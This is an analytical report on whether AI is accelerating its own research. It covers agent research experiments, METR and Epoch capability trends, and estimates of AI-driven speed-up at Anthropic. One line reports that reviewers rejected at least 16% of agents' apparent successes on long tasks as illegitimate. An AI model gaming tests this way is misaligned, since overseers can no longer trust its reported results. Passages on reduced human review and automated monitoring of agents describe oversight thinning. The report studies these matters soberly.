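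An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on model use and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a submission to the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave its paper on personas a 2 and its paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final draft. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

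The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small data sets, often artificial or hand-picked, and gave up too soon when the first tests failed. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the agent's paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

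The graders also objected that the agents had not justified their choice of data, had added little to earlier work and had written papers that were very hard to follow. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit. Each agent finished with over half of its model budget unspent, so it had the means to do more.

The agents had also received good advice from an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and noticed many of the flaws that the human graders later found. They added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but never went back to look for a better approach. Kirgis and colleagues think this was partly because the reviews listed the most damaging criticisms among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

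If AI reviewers can judge research reliably, developers could use their verdicts as the missing score for training agents. But the experiment cannot show whether these reviewers would recognise a good paper, because a reviewer that rejects two bad ones may reject everything.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same failures appeared. GPT-5.6 Sol did better at finding suitable real-world data, but it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving little for developing its best idea.

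Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own answers. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed instead. Kirgis and colleagues, who include the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor, disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation.

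Anthropic's figures for open-ended work look much better. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave it, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another Claude model. But "open-ended" means something different here. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. Nobody had told it how to find the cause, but success could be checked by whether the crashes stopped, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had no such test.

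A different Anthropic experiment comes closer to measuring judgement. Researchers collected 129 moments when a person working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A Claude model that knew how the session had turned out then compared each answer with the person's choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's answer better 51% of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, a few months later, 64% of the time. On 127 other occasions, when the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Models seem to be improving at this kind of decision, but they were still far from matching people at their best.

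### When people have to check the work

Most code is harder to check than a timed program but easier to check than a research paper. Automatic tests catch some errors, but people find others only by reading the code or using the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this checking at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the engineers' output within a year, measured in pull requests, the packages of changes that engineers submit for review and inclusion in the product.

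The company met the target in the tenth month. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They estimate that a developer's own use of AI raised output by about 46%, and that the rest of the increase came from company-wide trends. Developers did not reach the target merely by working longer or splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

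| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because there were more active developers, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. On these figures, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so they did more checking in total, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

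The company let more work through without human review, so review slowed it down less than it might have. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, so quality does not seem to have collapsed. But this is a crude test, because it misses unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain.

AI laboratories have the same problem. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change. The company tested this system on bugs that had passed its earlier checks and caused failures of its Claude website, and found that it would have caught about a third of them. People also review very little of what security monitoring flags. According to Mint, Anthropic has about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and software flags about 100,000 records of their activity each week for further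 automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

A company can therefore remove the human bottleneck by accepting less human checking. Whether that is wise depends on how easily errors are found. Customers eventually notice a bad change to a website, but a mistaken conclusion about whether a new model is safe may go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research on such questions could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents detect. The laboratory would then trust a model that it should not.

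### The same model with and without a score

Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues both used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in models cannot explain why agents did well in the first study and badly in the second. A likely reason is that agents in the first study had a score to work from. They could see within an hour or so when a method had failed, and they could use a leaderboard to choose which method to build on. In the second study, the agents had to judge whether a bad result meant that the idea was wrong or that the test was too weak, and they usually concluded that the idea was wrong. This difference would be expected if search can replace understanding only where there is a reliable measure of success.

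But the two studies also set different standards, because the agents that worked on alignment faults did not have to be original. 98% of their methods for sycophancy built on one published approach, and the NeurIPS graders might have rejected those as well. A self-improvement loop needs methods that work more than it needs new ones, so the NeurIPS standard may be too strict.

How much too strict this standard is depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, machines can already do much of the work that matters. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of the work at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research.

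People also have to build the benchmarks that score the agents' work. When the alignment agents worked on a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, so the researchers had to assemble and validate several for each fault. Benchmarks need replacing as models outgrow them, and people can't write one for a fault they haven't noticed. Chen and colleagues add that some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each result took a few days instead of half an hour, the search would be far slower.

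### How the two objections fare

The claim that a designer must understand the mind it improves looks weak after these experiments. Agents found training methods that changed how models behaved, although nobody could fully explain how the models' internal settings produced that behaviour. Walsh's complaint that deep learning had not improved deep learning is also weaker than in 2016, because AI systems now speed up training code and devise training methods.

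None of these experiments used an improved model as the researcher for the next round. They lasted hours or days, and the alignment agents stopped when their time ran out or their scores levelled off. The experiments show that machines can do some of the work in one round of the loop, but they give little evidence about how many rounds could follow. The record of learning programs that improved for a while and then stalled is therefore still evidence against unlimited self-improvement.

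The objection that machines lack understanding also survives as the narrower claim that research needs judgement where no measure exists. The NeurIPS experiment supports this claim, but only for two questions and the models of mid-2026.

The objection that intelligence depends on society is also somewhat weaker now. Chollet expected a superhuman AI to be one more contributor to civilization, but agents can now provide some of what a scientist gets from colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold sessions to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as people turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Agents also seem to benefit from one another. In Chen and colleagues' work on sycophancy, agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they had a shared forum and 17.1% when they didn't.

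They also needed human society's written record. Without the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap they closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each of these conditions was run only once, so the differences could be partly due to chance. Dependence on past research also does not by itself mean that people have to keep writing more of it.

Collins and Thorne's version of the objection is that experts learn from one another what to take seriously and what to ignore. This fits the NeurIPS experiment surprisingly well, because the agents had the right criticisms in writing but could not tell which were fatal. There are other explanations, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became locked into their first approach. An expert could test the objection by ranking the criticisms and giving the agents another week. If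 they then wrote a good paper, they had lacked the expert's sense of what mattered. If they still could not, their problem is more fundamental than a lack of contact with other scientists.

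## Whether measured growth shows that AI is accelerating itself

Experiments on single research tasks cannot show whether AI is speeding up AI progress as a whole. To find out, researchers track how fast new models improve. In 2026 the main measures were rising quickly, but AI companies were also quickly adding chips, staff and money every year, so their models could have improved exponentially without any help from AI.

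In the economists' equation, if research effort grows exponentially, so does software efficiency, whatever the value of r. Suppose efficiency doubles every year. If r is 2, research effort must have grown by about 41% a year, and if r is 0.5, it must have quadrupled each year. The loop could accelerate by itself only in the first case, but the efficiency curve is the same in both.

### Exponential progress without feedback

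Suppose a company multiplies its training compute by five every year, and people do all the research. Each fivefold increase raises a model's test score by 10.5 points, close to the rate that Cunningham and colleagues took from past models. The score then depends on the logarithm of compute:

score = 100 + 10.5 × log₅(compute)

Suppose also that the length of task the model can complete doubles with every 3.5 points.

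| Year | Compute | Score | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 minute |
| 1 | 5 | 110.5 | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 25 | 121 | about 1 hour |
| 3 | 125 | 131.5 | 8.5 hours |
| 4 | 625 | 142 | 68 hours |

The score rises by the same amount each year while the task length grows eightfold a year, and AI has contributed to neither. Growth could also speed up without AI feeding back into its own development. If the company started multiplying its compute by ten each year instead of five, the score would rise by 15 points a year, 43% faster than before.

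In the 2022 survey that Thorstad cites, Thompson and colleagues found the same relationship in fields such as chess and weather forecasting. In the example, the next 42 points would take another 625-fold increase in compute, regardless of how the results were scored. Progress of this kind slows when companies can no longer pay for the next such increase.

### Why one measure curves and the other is straight

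METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the tasks come from three collections, which cover machine learning research, software engineering and short pieces of computer work. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve to the results:

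chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

In January, METR (2026) estimated the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It also estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about seventeenfold a year.

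The Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and chooses the values that best explain all the scores together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a differs between benchmarks, which lets Epoch AI compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single test suits both. Epoch finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year.

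The second formula turns into the first if C is the logarithm of the horizon and D is the logarithm of the task's length. A steady rise in C then means that the horizon grows exponentially. This is why Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizon before comparing it with other measures. At recent rates, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 3.4 points on the index.

Neither curve therefore shows whether returns are proportionate, as claim 3 requires. On the index, a hyperbola would appear as a line that keeps getting steeper. The horizon is harder to interpret, because it could rise sharply even if AI were no more intelligent than people. An AI system that could finish any task a person could, however long, would have an infinite horizon.

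### The trouble with long horizons

METR says readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs the model to fail enough of the tasks. Once a model passes nearly all of them, the estimate depends on extending the fitted curve past the data.

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a gap of slightly more than two doublings, or about six months of progress at the recent rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate.

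The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of growth. When METR replaced its earlier set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the curve steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed.

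METR's doubling times are shorter for more recent periods, falling from 196 days since 2019 to 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. Either hyperbolic growth or a single change of pace in 2024 could produce this sequence, but later data fit the single change better. By October 2026, according to Metavert, METR's estimate for the period since 2023 was 129 days, almost the same as in January. If each doubling were still taking less time than the last, newer models should have lowered that figure. The evidence is incomplete, because several of the latest models have no published horizon and METR corrected some recent readings downwards in March.

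METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messier ones. A 50% success rate is also too low for a loop that has to run unattended, because ten independent steps would all succeed only about once in a thousand attempts. METR does not report a horizon at 99% reliability. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

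### How much comes from better software

If the stock of chips is fixed, AI can speed up its own development only through software, so it would help to know how much of past progress came from software. Researchers usually express this as algorithmic efficiency, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI combined its capability scores with data on training compute and found that the compute needed fell about sixfold each year. Other estimates mentioned earlier range from 1.5-fold at small scale to tenfold.

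The table shows why the range matters. It assumes that compute grows fivefold a year and that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Combined growth | Share of progress from software |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.5-fold | 20% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 41% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 53% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 59% |

If a company stopped buying chips, its rate of progress would immediately fall by four-fifths under the low estimate of software's contribution. Under the high estimate it would fall by about two-fifths, but the remaining progress might fade too, because researchers found those software gains while their teams and their supply of compute were growing.

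The estimates are also hard to reconcile. If each year compute grows fivefold and software improves sixfold, and each 2.7-fold gain in the two combined is worth 6.5 points, the index should rise by 22 points a year, but Epoch measured 14. At least one of the three assumptions must be too high, most likely the 6.5 points, because models trained with more compute usually also had newer software. Until researchers can separate the effects of compute and software, they cannot say precisely how much progress the inputs should have produced, and therefore how much of the measured progress to attribute to feedback.

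### The faster trend since 2024

Progress did speed up. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024, and that METR's horizon shows a 40% acceleration from October of that year. Progress also sped up on three of the four measures Epoch tested in April 2026, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

The timing makes AI feedback an unlikely cause, because AI gave researchers much less help in 2024 than it did two years later. Reasoning models are a better explanation. Epoch's index rose by 14 points a year at the frontier, where reasoning models dominate, but by only 6 points a year among non-reasoning models.

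Developers can also scale up a new method of this kind unusually fast. They train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which at first took a small share of their compute. They could therefore increase the compute they used for it much faster than their total compute, until it took up a large share of the total. That would speed up progress for only a few years.

If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, the line on Epoch's index should bend upwards, but it has been straight since September 2024. This is some evidence against strong feedback, but weak feedback could be present without visibly bending the line. If ideas have been getting harder to find, AI's help may be part of why progress hasn't slowed.

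In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend on Anthropic's own version of the index. The estimated speed-up depended on where Anthropic started the new trend. Starting it at Claude Opus 4.5 made it 1.9 times as steep as the old one, while starting it one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, made it 4.3 times as steep. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) considers more ordinary explanations, including that the jump rested on a single data point and that it followed an unusually large increase in compute.

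Todd's revenue figures show another way a total can accelerate. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies he counts grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. If one company grows 3.5-fold every year and another, which starts with a tenth of their combined revenue, grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Revenue does feed back into AI progress by paying for more chips, but this feedback adds inputs and would occur even if people did all the research.

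### Naam's case that the loop is weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also finds no upward trend in OpenAI's data on how its agents performed on real research tasks. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noahpinion summarises this part of his argument as the claim that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process.

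The task data are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers tend to give better agents harder problems, so the success rate can stay flat while the agents improve. AI that handles only short stretches of work can also still speed up the people who do the rest.

Naam estimates that each improvement would lead to another only a tenth to a fifth as large, so feedback would raise total progress by 11% to 25%.

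The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also describes, agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But we would expect rising costs on a scale like Epoch's, where each additional point takes the same percentage increase in compute and therefore a larger absolute increase. Costs could rise like this even with r above 1, as long as companies kept buying more chips.

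### Has AI doubled the pace at Anthropic?

Anthropic has set itself a more direct test, which is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Its automation index cannot show this, because it measures how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the work gets done.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, though less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less definite. It gave a central estimate of a factor just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)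 agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic did not consider the test met in September either, when it published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the card listed a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, listed 1.7 times.

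METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed outside estimate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

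The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, on which scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. This may also explain why Epoch's public index still showed a straight line. As thezvi points out, someone who saw only the released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate.

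METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, one of the main rival explanations, had not caused the acceleration. This makes the acceleration better evidence of feedback than the trends since 2024. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

If that guess is right, the result still falls slightly short of Anthropic's test. A 1.9-fold pace is 90% faster than before, and four-fifths of that is 72%, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Both figures are uncertain enough that the true value could be above or below two.

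METR's estimate depends on its measurement choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warned that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where models may improve faster than elsewhere, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. If it was, a return to the normal pace would look like acceleration.

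Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. The answers could still be consistent with a twofold speed-up of the whole company, which would happen if about 55% of the work became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same.

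Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements about the evidence.

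METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress over the following 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### Separating feedback from rising inputs

A doubling in the pace of progress could be the start of explosive growth or a one-time gain, even if AI caused all of it. The table shows how many points a capability index might gain each year in four hypothetical cases. In all four, human effort and compute keep growing at the same rate as before.

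| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| AI speeds up research once | 14 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| The speed-up fades as ideas get harder | 14 | 27 | 21 | 17 |
| Feedback keeps getting stronger | 14 | 27 | 52 | 100 |

METR's findings for the past year resemble Year 2, when the last three cases look the same. To tell those cases apart, researchers would need to see whether progress keeps outpacing the combined growth of human effort and compute as models improve.

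A test of whether AI is accelerating itself also has to account for changes in inputs. A company that spends ten times as much on running its agents may speed up its research even if the agents are no better than last year's, because it has bought more labour. More compute for experiments, purchased data or new staff can have the same effect. METR saw figures on headcount, agent spending and compute at Anthropic, but the public version of its report leaves out most of what it learned from them. A company can also speed up by copying methods its competitors have found, so the test is more convincing for the whole field than for one company.

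The clearest evidence would come from a period when a company stopped adding staff and chips. If progress continued at the same pace after the benefits of earlier hiring and purchases had run out, better AI would be the most likely reason. No leading company has published results from such a period.
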